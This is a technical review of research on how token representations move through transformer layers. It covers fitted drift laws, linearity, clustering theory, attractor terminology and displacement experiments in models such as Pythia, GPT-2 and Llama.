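Researchers fitted linear maps between layers before they fitted laws of motion. Yom Din, Karidi and colleagues (2023), in *Jump to Conclusions*, used such maps to read a model's prediction from its early layers. For each pair of layers, they used least squares to find the matrix that best turns the earlier state into the later one, using one random position from each of 9,000 Wikipedia sentences. In a 48-layer GPT-2, the top word from the mapped state matched the model's own choice over 20 percentage points more often than the top word from the unchanged state, up to layer 44. *Normalized Narrow Jump To Conclusions* (2024) uses a smaller map that compresses the state to a hundredth as many numbers.

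Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2024), in *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear*, measured how linear each layer is. They centred the states before and after the layer, scaled each set to a total squared length of 1, and found the matrix that best maps the first set to the second. The score is 1 minus that matrix's squared error, and it was close to 0.99 in GPT, Llama, OPT and BLOOM models.

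However, a layer that barely moves the states scores high whatever it computes. If the steps are a tenth as long as the centred states and unrelated to them, predicting no change scores 0.99. A fair test therefore scores the predicted step rather than the predicted state. When Razzhigaev and colleagues subtracted the old state and scored only what each layer adds, linearity fell considerably. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* explains that the architecture doesn't guarantee linearity, because what each block adds is a nonlinear function of the state.

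### Three rules for the next step

Quemy models the path of each token as

z(l+1) = z(l) + a_l(z(l)) + noise,

where z is a shortened state and a_l is the predicted step, or drift. The drift and the size of the noise depend only on the layer and the position, so two tokens at the same place get the same forecast. Quemy fitted the law on 80% of the tokens and tested it on the other 20%.

The shortened state has 16 coordinates instead of 768. To choose them, Quemy centred each layer's cloud and divided it by its radius, pooled the states of 8,000 tokens from all layers, and took the 16 leading principal components. These explain 83% of the pooled variance, but only 12% of the variance at the embedding and 52% at the output. Quemy credits the choice of 16 coordinates to Yom Din and colleagues, although their maps use every coordinate.

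Three estimators then compete to predict the step:

- *Local averaging*, also known as the Kramers-Moyal estimator, finds the 64 training tokens nearest to the state and averages their steps.
- The *affine map* uses one matrix and one constant vector per layer, fitted by least squares.
- The *quadratic map* adds the products of all pairs of coordinates. With 16 coordinates, it has 153 coefficients for each output.

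Suppose the state has one coordinate, and training tokens at −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 take steps of 4, 1, 0, 1 and 4. A test token at 1.5 follows the same squaring rule, so its true step is 2.25. The best affine fit is a flat line, which predicts 2. The quadratic map predicts 2.25, and local averaging over the two nearest training tokens predicts 2.5.

The score is R², the share of the variance in the test tokens' steps that the forecast explains. Forecasting the average step for every token scores about 0, so predicting only the movement that all tokens share does not raise the score.

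| Components kept | Quadratic map, median R² | Affine map, median R² |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| 16 | 0.83 | 0.69 |
| 32 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| 64 | 0.85 | 0.81 |

In Pythia-160M, the quadratic map outperformed the affine map at all twelve steps between layers and at every width. In Pythia-410M, it did so at all 24 steps at widths up to 32, but at only 9 steps at width 64. At that width it needs 2,145 coefficients per output, and the smaller sample for this model has only 9,549 training tokens. When Quemy cut the Pythia-160M training set to that size, the quadratic map outperformed the affine map at only four of the twelve steps at width 64, so the weaker result in Pythia-410M is due to a shortage of data.

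Local averaging beat the affine map at eleven of twelve steps with 16 components, but at only one step with 64 components. With more components, the distance to the nearest 64 tokens grew from 11% to 28% of the cloud's radius, so they were no longer close.

Quemy also measured the likelihood of the observed steps under each law, which depends on the noise as well as the drift. When both laws had a separate noise variance for each coordinate, local averaging beat the affine map at all twelve steps. When only the affine map's noise included correlations between coordinates, the affine map did better at eight of the twelve. At the step from layer 5 to layer 6, even a law with the same forecast for every token beat local averaging when its noise included such correlations. Likelihoods can therefore be used to compare two drifts only if both laws use the same kind of noise.

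### Why a linear rule looks curved in 16 components

The quadratic map's wins suggest that the blocks bend the paths. But leaving out 752 coordinates can produce the same result.

Suppose the state in the one-coordinate example has a second coordinate, y, and each block adds y to the first coordinate, x. If y = x² for every token, tokens at x = −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 move by 4, 1, 0, 1 and 4. A researcher who keeps only x sees a quadratic drift, although the block's rule is linear. If x and y instead have a joint normal distribution, the average y at each x is a linear function of x, so the drift looks linear.

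Quemy tested for this with a synthetic flow that is affine in all 768 coordinates. It moves each real state by the fitted affine map and adds the leftover from another randomly chosen token. In 16 components, the quadratic map still had a higher R² than the affine map at all twelve steps, with a median lead of 0.074, compared with 0.083 for the real flow. When Quemy replaced the real states with normally distributed points that had the same mean and covariance, the quadratic map did not beat the affine map at any step.

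The curvature in 16 components therefore comes mostly from the shape of the cloud. At 64 components, the lead was 0.042 in the real flow and 0.018 in the synthetic one, so the blocks seem to add some curvature of their own.

### Three per cent for averages, 17 per cent for single states

At full width, the affine map explained between 57% and 91% of the variance in the steps of averaged paths. A nonlinear correction added only 0.8 to 3.3 percentage points. Because a fitted network may miss part of the nonlinearity, Quemy planted a known nonlinear term, and the network recovered 55% of it. After correcting for this, the non-affine share of the step was about 3.4%.

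For 64,000 individual states, the same procedure gave a median of 17%, with a range of 2% to 25% across layers.

Averaging can turn a nonlinear rule into a nearly linear one. For example, a neuron that passes on positive inputs and outputs zero otherwise has a sharp corner in its response at zero. Suppose that each token's inputs vary across contexts around the token's average, with a standard deviation of 1. Three tokens with average inputs of −0.1, 0 and 0.1 then have average outputs of 0.351, 0.399 and 0.451, which lie almost on a straight line. The neuron's response to individual inputs still has the corner, but averaging over contexts smooths it out.

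This explanation requires the nonlinearity to depend more on context than on the token itself. Balogh (2026), in *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted*, found this in GPT-2 Medium by replacing one feed-forward network at a time with a linear map and measuring the drop in performance at each position. At the three layers Balogh examined, features of the token such as its frequency and part of speech explained at most 1.3% of the variation in that drop.

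Quemy doesn't separate attention from the feed-forward networks, but *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?* (Whipp, 2026) measures the feed-forward networks in the same model, Pythia-160M. On individual tokens, the best affine map had an R² of 0.45 for the second block's feed-forward network and 0.99 for the last, so at least some of the nonlinearity is in these networks. Adding a few products of inputs at full width raised R² by less than 0.01 in the typical block, so the nonlinearity isn't a simple quadratic.

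The fit can also be poor for many output coordinates even when the overall R² is high. In GPT-2's third block, Whipp found an overall R² of 0.996 but only 0.16 for the median output coordinate, because a single direction carried nearly all the variance. Even a small error can have a large effect on the output. In Pythia-160M's first block, the affine map had an R² of 0.92, yet replacing the feed-forward network with it raised the model's perplexity by 52. Perplexity is the number of equally likely words that would be as hard to guess between. So knowing that 3% or 17% of a step is non-affine doesn't tell us how much the prediction depends on that part.

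### Do states move towards denser regions?

One natural guess is that layers move tokens towards places where many other tokens already are. *Mean shift*, a standard method for finding clusters, does this by repeatedly moving each point to a weighted average of its neighbours. *FLSL* (2023) shows that its update has the same form as attention. In the notation of stochastic equations, the guess is

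a(x) = D ∇log p(x),

where p is the density of tokens, ∇log p points towards higher density, and D is the noise covariance.

To test this, Quemy estimated the direction of increasing density at each token from the average position of its 48 nearest neighbours, which shifts toward the side where more of them lie. Quemy then took the cosine between this direction and the token's actual step, and subtracted the cosine obtained with another token's density direction.

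The average difference was −0.008, and the difference at each layer lay between −0.116 and +0.053. The test can detect uphill motion, since the same procedure gave about 0.90 on a synthetic cloud with the same number of points and dimensions that was designed to move uphill in density. Subtracting the shared push gave −0.02, and using individual states instead of averages gave 0.05.

A low cosine alone doesn't show that the model fails, because a suitable D could turn the step away from the direction of increasing density. But D can't turn it by 90 degrees or more. If g is the gradient of the log density, the step is Dg, and their dot product gᵀDg is positive for any valid covariance D. In the synthetic clouds, which used three kinds of D, the dot product was positive for every token. In Pythia-160M it was positive for 48% of tokens, compared with 49% for mismatched pairs.

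Even with these controls, expansion of the whole cloud may partly cancel a pull towards local clusters. Expansion moves every token outwards, away from the dense centre, and subtracting the mean step doesn't remove this movement. Repeating the test after rescaling each layer's cloud to the same size would check for this.

The result also concerns the density of the whole vocabulary, but attention acts among the tokens of one text, where a different density could matter. *Emergence of the transformer architecture as the score of entropic laws* (2026) derives such a case, in which moving each token up the gradient of a function of the whole sentence produces an attention term. The gradient has two other terms, so even there attention alone is not an exact gradient.

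### What "rotational" means here

Steps could still run downhill on some other landscape if the drift is the gradient of a single function, called a *potential*. Quemy fitted the best cubic potential and compared its gradient, which is quadratic, with an unrestricted quadratic drift. The gradient explained 55% to 96% as much as the unrestricted drift. The remaining 4% to 45% is the *rotational share*.

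Most of the measured rotation appears to come from the linear part of the blocks' rule. A synthetic flow with the real affine map and no curvature had a rotational share of 3% to 42%. A flow that kept only the symmetric part of the map is a gradient at full width and so has no rotation there, but it still showed a share of 1% to 23% in 16 components. Some of the measured rotation is therefore also an effect of the projection. The share also depends on how strongly the fit penalises large coefficients. At the last layer, a penalty a hundred times stronger raised the share from 4% to 19%.

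The word "rotational" can mislead, because tokens need not go round anything. Suppose again that every block reads the second coordinate and writes a tenth of it along the first. Every token moves in a straight line. But the matrix of this rule is half symmetric and half antisymmetric:

(0, 0.1; 0, 0) = (0, 0.05; 0.05, 0) + (0, 0.05; −0.05, 0).

For a round cloud, the best potential explains only half of this drift, so its rotational share is 50%. Fernando and Guitchounts look for rotation in the complex eigenvalues of each layer's Jacobian, but the matrix for this drift has no complex eigenvalues. The shares of 4% to 45% therefore show that a potential can't describe the whole drift, but they don't show that tokens circulate.

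### Ranks that survive twelve blocks

The cloud of token representations moves a long way between the embedding and the output, but tokens largely keep their positions relative to one another. Quemy measured this with the *intraclass correlation*, after rescaling each property within each layer to have mean 0 and variance 1 across tokens. The correlation is the share of the variance that lies between tokens rather than between layers of the same token. It is 1 if each token keeps the same rescaled value in every layer, and about 0.08 if the thirteen layers are unrelated.

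The cosine between a token's state and the average state of all tokens had a correlation of 0.75 in Pythia-160M and 0.77 in Pythia-410M. For local density, measured by the distance to the tenth-nearest token, the correlation was 0.79 to 0.87 across both models and a second collection of texts. A token that starts close to the direction of the average state, or in a crowded region, therefore tends to stay there.

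Other properties behaved differently in the two models. In Pythia-160M, the rank order of state lengths at the output was almost unrelated to the order at the embedding (a correlation of −0.17), while in Pythia-410M much of it remained (+0.47). When states were ranked by the number of entries that account for most of their length, the order reversed in the smaller model (−0.59) but not in the larger one (+0.59). The reversal happened at the last step, which includes the final normalisation, so the last block may not have caused it.

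Token frequency could explain part of the preserved density. Rare tokens have noisier averages, and Quemy averaged the same positions at every layer, so a rare token could lie far from the others in all of them because its sample is small. Averaging over the same number of contexts for every token would show how much of the correlation remains.

### Running the law from start to finish

A fitted model that predicts single steps well can still fail when it runs on its own output. Salfati (2026), in *Variance Is Not Importance*, found this when replacing blocks with linear maps. Replacing the last block of Mistral 7B raised perplexity by only 1.71, but replacing five blocks in sequence lowered R² from 0.94 to 0.60 and raised perplexity by 151. Each replacement changed the states that the next map received.

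Quemy started each test token at its real embedding state and applied the fitted law twelve times, each time adding the predicted step and a new random draw from the fitted noise. The simulated tokens ended up too close together. Their spread was 0.53 of the real spread in the middle of the network, 0.87 before the last step and about a quarter after it. Repeated averaging doesn't always shrink a cloud of points, since the same procedure doubled the spread of a synthetic cloud that should have stayed the same size.

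Quemy then gave each simulated token the whole sequence of residuals from one real token, instead of a fresh draw at every layer. At the first eleven steps, the spread rose to between 0.93 and 1.19 times the real spread, compared with 0.45 to 0.91 for fresh draws. Only the last step still halved the spread. Quemy concludes that part of the fitted noise is specific to each token and persists from layer to layer, whereas fresh draws replace it each time.

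Redrawing something that real tokens keep can't be the whole reason for the shrinking. The share of tokens that land in a region is the share at each starting point times the probability of moving from there into the region, summed over all starting points. This sum doesn't involve earlier layers, so a law with the right probabilities at each point would reproduce the cloud at every layer, even if it mixed up which token is where. The shrinking must come from errors in the fitted probabilities, for example because real residuals aren't normally distributed.

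The sequences of real residuals correct both the link between layers and the shape of the residuals within each layer. Drawing each layer's residual from a different real token would separate the two corrections, because it would keep the realistic shape but break the link. If the spread then stayed close to 1, the link between layers would not be what restored it.

"Noise" is a poor name for the residual. Besides the influence of other tokens, it contains the curvature that the drift misses and, for rare tokens, the peculiarities of the few contexts that were averaged. We can still use the size of the residual to estimate how far off a one-layer forecast is likely to be, but it doesn't justify simulating a token's path as a random walk around the drift. Quemy describes the noise term as what the drift leaves unexplained, not as an established diffusion, and proposes a law in which each token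 keeps a fixed component along its whole path.

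## Deciding whether paths converge

Papers on token paths often report that the paths converge in the late layers, and some call the places where they gather attractors. Pandey and colleagues, for instance, treat a convergence index of 0.41 to 0.58 for related prompts as evidence of "attractor basins". In dynamical systems theory, these terms imply specific predictions that most published measurements don't test.

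### What each term predicts in a finite network

Let F be the rule that turns one state into the next. A *fixed point* is a state x that F leaves unchanged, so F(x) = x. An *attractor* is a state or set of states that nearby paths move towards and return to after a small displacement. Its *basin* is the set of starting states whose paths end there. *Contraction* means that F brings nearby states closer together, multiplying the distance between them by at most a constant k below 1.

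A fixed point attracts nearby states if every eigenvalue of the Jacobian there has magnitude below 1. Contraction is stricter because it also requires the largest singular value to be below 1. For example, the matrix (0.5, 4; 0, 0.5) has only the eigenvalue 0.5, so applying it repeatedly eventually shrinks every displacement toward zero. But the first application turns the displacement (0, 1) into (4, 0.5), and the displacement stays longer than it was at the start until the sixth application, which would be halfway through a 12-block model.

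Farid argues that a network of finite depth needs finite-time versions of terms like attractor.

| Term | Prediction for a network of finite depth |
|---|---|
| Fixed point | A token that reaches the state stays there through all later blocks |
| Contraction | A small difference between two runs shrinks from block to block |
| Attractor | A displaced path moves back before the last block |
| Basin | Paths recover from small displacements but not from large ones |
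| Metastable state | Paths stay nearby for many blocks, then leave without being displaced |

The finite-time Lyapunov exponent puts a number on contraction. If δ(l) is the difference between two runs after l blocks, the exponent over the next n blocks is

λ = (1/n) ln( |δ(l+n)| / |δ(l)| ).

A difference that shrinks from 10 to 6 over ten blocks has λ = −0.051, which means it shrinks by about 5% per block. The baseline is 0, because the residual stream copies a difference unchanged if the blocks' outputs don't depend on it. In Pythia, Farid found that training makes each layer stretch small differences more, although the directions that successive layers stretch become less aligned. This is evidence against contraction within single layers, but it doesn't settle whether differences shrink over the whole stack.

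### Four findings called convergence

Researchers have reported that related prompts end up near each other, that steps get smaller, that variance concentrates in a few directions, and that paths return after being displaced. Each of these can happen without the others.

The convergence index can rise even when no two states move closer together, because it uses states rescaled to length one. Suppose the states for two animal prompts and two vehicle prompts all have length 10 and are perpendicular to one another, so the index is 0. The blocks then mark each prompt's category by adding one vector of length 20 to both animal states and another to both vehicle states, each perpendicular to everything else. The cosine between the animal states rises to 0.8 and the index to 0.78, but the animal states are still 14.1 units apart.

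Steps can get smaller without the paths getting closer together. Suppose each block adds a fixed vector, whatever the state, and each vector is half as long as the one the previous block added. Every path slows almost to a halt, but the distance between any two paths stays the same. Relative speed can fall even more easily, because it drops when the state grows, even if the steps don't shrink.

*Variance concentrates in a few directions.* If a cloud of points that is equally wide in two directions stretches tenfold along one of them, that direction then holds 99% of the variance, even though no two points have moved closer together.

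*Displaced paths return.* Only this finding meets the definition of an attractor, and it can be true without the other three. A model could have thousands of attractors, one for each likely next word. Related prompts could then end far apart, and the variance could fill many directions. Testing for return requires displacement experiments, in which a researcher changes a state during a run and checks whether the path comes back.

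### How a shared push imitates convergence

Cosine similarity is the most common measure of closeness, and a push shared by all tokens can mislead it badly. Two states of length 50 that are 10 units apart have a cosine of

1 − 10²/(2 × 50²) = 0.98.

Suppose two states are each 50 units long and 10 units apart, so the angle between them is 11.5 degrees. Adding the same vector of length 200, perpendicular to both, makes each state 206 units long. Their cosine is then 1 − 10²/(2 × 206²), or 0.999, and the angle falls to 2.8 degrees, but the distance between them is still 10.

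The higher cosine does affect the next block, because the block normalises its input and the difference between the two normalised inputs is now about a quarter as large. But the model hasn't lost any information about that difference. If a later block adds the opposite vector, the cosine returns to 0.98, whereas a contraction would have shrunk the difference before normalisation.

Three measures avoid the illusion:

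- The raw distance between two states, which a shared push can't change.
- That distance divided by the average distance between random pairs of tokens at the same layer. A pair 10 apart in a cloud where random pairs are 40 apart scores 0.25. The score stays at 0.25 if the whole cloud doubles in size, and falls only if the pair draws together relative to the rest.
- The cosine after subtracting the layer's mean state, with the mean computed on other texts.

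The second measure is the most useful single number for token clusters, because it doesn't change when all the representations shift by the same vector or grow by the same factor. The raw distance is still worth reporting, since a pair can get closer in relative terms just because the rest of the cloud spreads out.

### Tokens as particles that attract one another

There is a mathematical reason to expect clusters. In the model of Geshkovski and colleagues, which Farid summarises, tokens are particles on a sphere of radius 1, a stand-in for normalisation. Each token moves towards a weighted average of all the tokens. In the simplest case, in which all the attention matrices equal the identity, the velocity of token i is

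dx_i/dt = P_i ( Σ_j w_ij x_j ), with w_ij proportional to exp(β x_i · x_j).

P_i removes the part of the pull that would move the token off the sphere. The constant β sets how heavily a token weights others that point in a similar direction. Tokens that are already aligned pull each other harder. Given unlimited depth, all the tokens gather at a single point.

Paths that eventually converge may take a very long time to do so. Suppose two equally large groups of tokens sit 60 degrees apart. With β = 1, a token gives 38% of its attention to the other group, so it turns towards that group at 19 degrees per layer at first. With β = 20, it gives each token in the other group 1/22,000 of the weight it gives each token in its own, and it moves less than a tenth of a degree towards the other group over 32 layers. The groups are metastable, meaning that they would eventually merge, but only long after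 a network of ordinary depth had ended.

Bruno, Pasqualotto and Agazzi (2025), in *A multiscale analysis of mean-field transformers in the moderate interaction regime*, describe three phases when the number of tokens is large and β grows with it. The tokens first collapse quickly onto a low-dimensional subspace. They then form clusters, and finally the clusters slowly merge one after another.

The basic results assume that every layer has the same weights, that there is no feed-forward network, and that every token attends to every other. In GPT-type models, each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. In *Two-Clustering Regime of Token Dynamics in Causal Attention*, Nguyen, Do and colleagues (2026) study this causal attention with weights that can change with depth, and find that tokens gather at two opposite points on the sphere. These points lie along the direction that the value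 matrix (which determines what attention copies) amplifies most. The proof requires this matrix to be symmetric, with the same eigenvectors in every layer, and it still leaves out the feed-forward network.

### Random weights and trained feed-forward networks

Whether paths converge depends heavily on the assumptions. In *Clustering in Deep Stochastic Transformers*, Fedorov, Sander and colleagues (2026) drew a new random value matrix for every layer, as happens when training starts. In the limit of many layers, this randomness can prevent the tokens from all collapsing to one point. Two tokens either merge or end up exactly opposite each other, and the probability of each outcome depends on β and the number of dimensions. In simulations with more tokens, opposite groups also persisted.

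Two groups of tokens at opposite points on the sphere lie on a single line, so almost all the variance is in one direction even though the groups are as far apart as the sphere allows. A low effective rank therefore doesn't show that tokens have come together. Fedorov and colleagues also leave out the feed-forward network and randomise only the value matrices.

In *Training-Induced Escape from Token Clustering in a Mean-Field Formulation of Transformers*, Isobe, Inoue and Imaizumi (2026) put the feed-forward network back and train it with the attention weights fixed. The tokens cluster in the first layers, stay clustered through most of the network, and can leave the clusters near the end.

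The reason is economy. The loss depends only on where the tokens are after the last layer, and a penalty makes large feed-forward weights expensive. If an early layer pushed tokens out of a cluster, attention would pull them back before the end, and the cost of that push would be wasted. The cheapest solution is to push late. For a network of depth T, Isobe and colleagues prove that the energy gap, which measures how far the tokens are from a clustered arrangement, is at most

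C ( e^(−at) + e^(−a(T−t)) )

at depth t. With a = 0.5 and T = 32, this bound is about C at either end and 0.0007 C in the middle.

The proof assumes symmetric attention weights shared by all layers, a simplified feed-forward network, and tokens that lean towards a cluster at the start. The supporting simulations use 64 particles in two dimensions, and the researchers say these are not measurements of pretrained models. In many open models, token representations turn by a large angle at the last layer, which fits this account. But this would also happen if the tokens had never clustered, so testing the account requires measuring the middle layers.

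### Looking for clusters in trained models

*Part 1*, the first post of a 2026 series on the forum LessWrong, tests the theory on GPT-2, BERT and ALBERT. ALBERT applies the same block at every layer, so it meets the assumption of shared weights, and researchers can run it for more layers than it was built for. The prompts range from two short sentences to passages of about 500 tokens, including Wikipedia text, French prose and code. The main measure is the share of token pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.9.

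| Model | Layers run | Share of close pairs, trained | Share of close pairs, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 12 | 0.87–0.97 | not tested |
| GPT-2 large | 36 | 0.01–0.16 | about 0.75 |
| ALBERT base | 12 | about 0 | 1.0 |
| ALBERT base | up to 48 | about 1.0 | 1.0 |
| ALBERT XL | 48 | below 0.30 | not tested |

With random weights, ALBERT base's token representations collapsed by about the third layer. With trained weights, they barely clustered at the model's normal depth and collapsed only when it ran for many more layers. The researchers conclude that the architecture collapses by default and that training slows the collapse. The comparison supports this conclusion for these models, and it fits the theory better than it fits the idea that models learn to gather tokens together.

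The post is less convincing about lasting clusters in trained models because it computes cosines without subtracting the mean state. If 90% of the squared length of every state comes from one shared vector, any two tokens have a cosine of about 0.9 even if the rest of their states is unrelated. The high proportion of close pairs in GPT-2 small could therefore come largely from such a vector.

Farid's measurements of a 12-block GPT-2 also support this. The measure is the length of the average of the tokens' unit vectors, which is 1 if all tokens point in the same direction. The square of this length is the average cosine over all pairs. With random weights, the length rose from 0.19 to 0.80 over the layers. In the trained model, it was 0.81 at the embedding and stayed between 0.76 and 0.87. The trained model's tokens were therefore strongly aligned before any attention, and the blocks hardly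 changed their alignment.

The researchers found groups of tokens with a clustering algorithm that accepts groups as small as two, and they counted a group as continuing into the next layer if the overlap was at least a tenth. In a Wikipedia paragraph run through ALBERT base for 48 layers, they found about 287 groups, which lasted five layers on average and 27 at most. Because these criteria are so loose, an average life of five layers is weak evidence for the long-lived groups in the theory.

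The post's most informative result contradicts the simplest version of the theory, in which an energy that sums exp(β x_i · x_j) over all pairs of tokens can never fall from one layer to the next. In every trained run, the energy rose overall but fell at least once. Attraction alone can't lower the energy, so some blocks must push tokens apart. The energy also fell on most prompts in GPT-2 large with random weights, so training isn't the only possible source of these pushes.

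In *Dynamical Properties of Tokens in Self-Attention and Effects of Positional Encoding*, Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) derived conditions under which tokens move closer together or further apart, and compared them with how tokens move in GPT-2. When they removed normalisation and the feed-forward networks, the average distance between tokens grew exponentially with depth, as their theory predicted. In the full model, the distance grew in the early layers and then levelled off or fell, which the theory did not predict.

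The late fall in distances between tokens may not be convergence, because the average length of the states also levelled off or fell. If lengths and distances shrink in proportion, the angles between tokens stay the same, and the next block receives the same normalised inputs as it would without the shrinking. The ratio of distance to length would distinguish this shrinking from convergence. Pham and colleagues also plotted late-layer paths in two dimensions and saw groups with similar shapes, but a shared update can make many paths look alike.

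They also trained language models whose attention weights were constrained to draw tokens together or drive them apart. On Wikipedia articles, perplexity was 33.05 when the weights drew tokens together, 32.37 without constraints, and 32.07 when they drove tokens apart. The differences are small but larger than the spread between runs, so strong convergence seems to hurt performance slightly.

### A weak pull on summary statistics

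In *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models*, Song, Li and colleagues (2026) use two measures that don't change when every token's state shifts by the same vector. For each of 96 long documents, they compute the distance between its mean state and the mean of the other documents, relative to the spread of its own tokens. They also compute the participation ratio of the document's tokens around its own mean. They exclude the embedding, the last block and any tokens whose state vectors are unusually long.

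In eight trained models with 28 to 48 blocks, both numbers reached the same small region about a tenth of the way through the network and stayed there. The participation ratio there was about 117, so the tokens of a document still varied in many directions. Most of 156 runs with random weights drifted away from this region. Runs with small initial weights mostly collapsed towards a few directions, and runs with large ones mostly moved to where documents were hard to tell apart.

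Song and colleagues then fitted one equation of motion to all the trained models. Near the centre of the region, deviations shrank by about 1.1% per layer (uncertainty range 0.5% to 3%). At 1.1%, 70% of a deviation remains after 32 layers. In models with random weights, deviations grew by 2.2% per layer and would double over 32 layers. The pull toward the centre in the trained models was about half as large as the typical fluctuation from layer to layer.

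This is the best observational evidence for contraction, but it concerns two statistics of a document, not the states of its tokens. A cooking article and a legal contract can have the same values for both statistics while their token states are far apart. The equation also assumes that every layer follows the same law.

### What late-layer observations can establish

Observation is enough to rule out full collapse in the models that Song and colleagues measured. A collapsed cloud of token representations has a participation ratio near 1, and a push shared by all the tokens could not raise that ratio to the 117 they measured.

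Partial clustering remains unproven. Quemy found no general movement towards denser regions in Pythia-160M, but tested the whole vocabulary rather than the tokens of one text. Repeating the LessWrong measurements with distances taken relative to those between random pairs would address both the shared push and the choice of tokens.

Observing that the paths of natural prompts converge can't establish that there is an attractor, because the prompts differ in more than their current states. Attention brings different information into each path at every layer. Two animal prompts may end up close because the blocks detected an animal in each and added the same vector to both states, without any attractor pulling the states together.

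The opposite error is to see two paths separate and conclude that the blocks don't contract. Suppose every block shrinks the difference between two paths by 10%, but their different contexts add 2 units to it in each block. Two paths that start 10 units apart will drift towards a distance of 20, where the 2 units lost in each block equal the 2 units gained. Running the same text twice and displacing one state in the second run removes the difference in context.

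## Displacing a path to see whether it returns

If an attractor keeps a token's state on its path, and a researcher displaces that state partway through a run, the state should return to where it would have been in an undisturbed run of the same text.

Call the undisturbed state h and the displaced state h + δ. After the next block, the difference between the two runs is

δ′ = δ + f(h + δ) − f(h).

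If the block adds the same vector in both runs, the difference between them stays at δ. It shrinks only if the displacement changes what the block adds, and the change points at least partly against δ. Attention therefore can't bring a path back just by supplying the same context again. Suppose a displacement deletes a vector that marks "Paris", and a later block copies that vector from an earlier token in both runs. The undisturbed state now contains the vector twice and the displaced state contains it once, so the two are as far apart as before. The path hasn't returned, although the prediction may recover because both states now contain "Paris".

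### Moving states to points on a grid

In *Transformer Dynamics*, Fernando and Guitchounts displaced states in Llama 3.1 8B and called the procedure teleporting.

1. They pooled the states of 1,000 Wikipedia passages at all 64 recording points, subtracted the overall mean and computed the first two principal components.
2. They laid a grid of 10 by 10 evenly spaced points over the plane of these two components.
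3. They turned each grid point back into a state with 4,096 entries by multiplying its two coordinates by the components and adding the mean.
4. They ran one control sentence, "I'm sorry, Dave. I'm afraid I can't do that."
5. At the input to layer 0, 7, 15, 23 or 31, they replaced the sentence's state with each of the 100 grid states in turn, and plotted where the path went in the plane over the next 12 sublayers, or six blocks.

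After replacements at layers 7, 15 and 23, the paths varied less and stayed closer to the control path than after replacements at layers 0 and 31, when they often ended far from it. Fernando and Guitchounts conclude that the model may correct its own errors, and they place this attractor-like behaviour in the lower layers. Their results don't support that location well, since layer 0 was one of the two worst depths and recovery was still good at layer 23.

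The poor results at both ends may have little to do with attractors. Layer 31 is the last block, so only one recording point remains after the replacement, and the path has no further layers in which to return. At layer 0, the replacement is probably far too long. Embeddings in the instruction-tuned version of this model are shorter than 1.11, while the grid states include a mean over all depths, where states are much longer. The size of a block's addition doesn't depend on the length of the state, so it would be hard for the early blocks to cancel such a large displacement.

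The method also moves a state much further than the plot shows, because it deletes the part of the state perpendicular to the plane. Suppose a state lies 10 units from the overall mean, with a component of 6 units in the plane and one of 8 units perpendicular to it. Replacing it with a grid point 1 unit away in the plane moves it √(1² + 8²), or about 8.1 units. A path that then moves back towards the control in the plane may still be far from it in the other 4,094 dimensions.

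The experiment also needs a comparison with random states at the same distance from the original. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) describes an earlier experiment by Gurnee that used this control. Gurnee replaced states with approximations from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rebuilds a state from a few learned directions. These approximations changed the model's predictions more than random states at the same distance did, so the effect of a replacement depends on more than how far it moves the state. Fernando and Guitchounts say that teleporting may not show how the model responds to subtler changes, and suggest adding noise or swapping states between texts instead.

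### A disturbance that seems to wash out

Adding a vector to a state disturbs it less than replacing it. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) added vectors for concepts such as "origami" to the tokens of one sentence in Llama 3.1 8B. Over the following layers, the cosine between the disturbed and undisturbed states rose back towards 1, and the part of their difference along the added vector decayed exponentially. The paper concludes that the network actively weakens the disturbance.

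Neither measurement shows that the path returned. The cosine between the two states rises whenever both grow and their difference doesn't. The difference's component along the added vector shrinks if later blocks rotate the difference. If the difference is (6, 0) after the injection and (0, 6) ten layers later, that component has fallen to zero, but the states are still 6 units apart. The raw distance between the states would show whether the path returned, but the paper doesn't report it.

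Another result in *Detecting the Disturbance* suggests that the information survived. The paper disturbed one of five sentences at layer 2, asked the model which one it was, and read the model's answer from the last token's state at each depth. The answer was right 28% of the time at layer 4 and 72% at layer 20, compared with 20% for guessing. Attention had carried the effect of the disturbance to the last token, so a fading difference at the disturbed tokens wouldn't mean that the model had erased that effect.

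### Few expanding directions in the middle layers

A block's full Jacobian gives the block's effect on a very small displacement. In *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, Fernando and Guitchounts compared the Jacobians of neighbouring blocks and tracked how this effect changes with depth in Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B.

In Llama, they distinguish three depth ranges. Layers 0 to 4 distort differences strongly, with the largest singular value about a million times the smallest. In layers 5 to 19, this ratio falls to between 100 and 1,000, and only 17% to 30% of the eigenvalues of the average Jacobian have a magnitude above 1. From layer 20 on, the ratio rises again to between 100,000 and a million, and the eigenvalues spread out again. OLMo and Gemma showed similar patterns. (An appendix gives 33% to 61% as the range of the expanding share, without naming the layers, so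 the exact share is uncertain.)

The middle layers are therefore the most likely place for paths to draw together, but they don't contract every difference. Even if only 17% of the 4,096 eigenvalues are above 1 in magnitude, that is about 700, and one is enough for a matrix to stretch some differences. The depth ranges also only partly explain the teleportation results. Recovery was good at layers 7 and 15, which are in the middle range, but also at layer 23, which is in the range where expansion resumes.

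### Why funnelling isn't contraction

Multiplying the Jacobians of all the blocks gives the effect of the whole stack on a small difference. Fernando and Guitchounts summarised this product by its effective rank,

exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ), with pᵢ = σᵢ² / Σⱼ σⱼ²,

where the σᵢ are the singular values. The effective rank was 6.7 in Llama and 5.9 in Gemma. In OLMo it was about 326 with random weights and about 42 after training, so training concentrated the effect of small displacements into far fewer directions. The OLMo figures are the fair comparison, because both come from the same architecture. The method kept at most 512 directions, so the value for random weights may be too low.

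A low effective rank doesn't show that paths draw together, and neither does variance concentrated in a few directions. Effective rank depends only on the relative sizes of the singular values, so multiplying them all by 1,000 leaves it unchanged. Suppose a stack stretches seven directions by a factor of 1,000 and leaves the other 4,089 as they were. Its effective rank is 7.1, close to Llama's, although no difference between two states has shrunk. A random displacement of length 1 would come out of this stack about 41 units long, pointing almost entirely along the seven stretched directions. The displaced paths would all end near the same seven-dimensional space, but much further from the original path than they were at the start.

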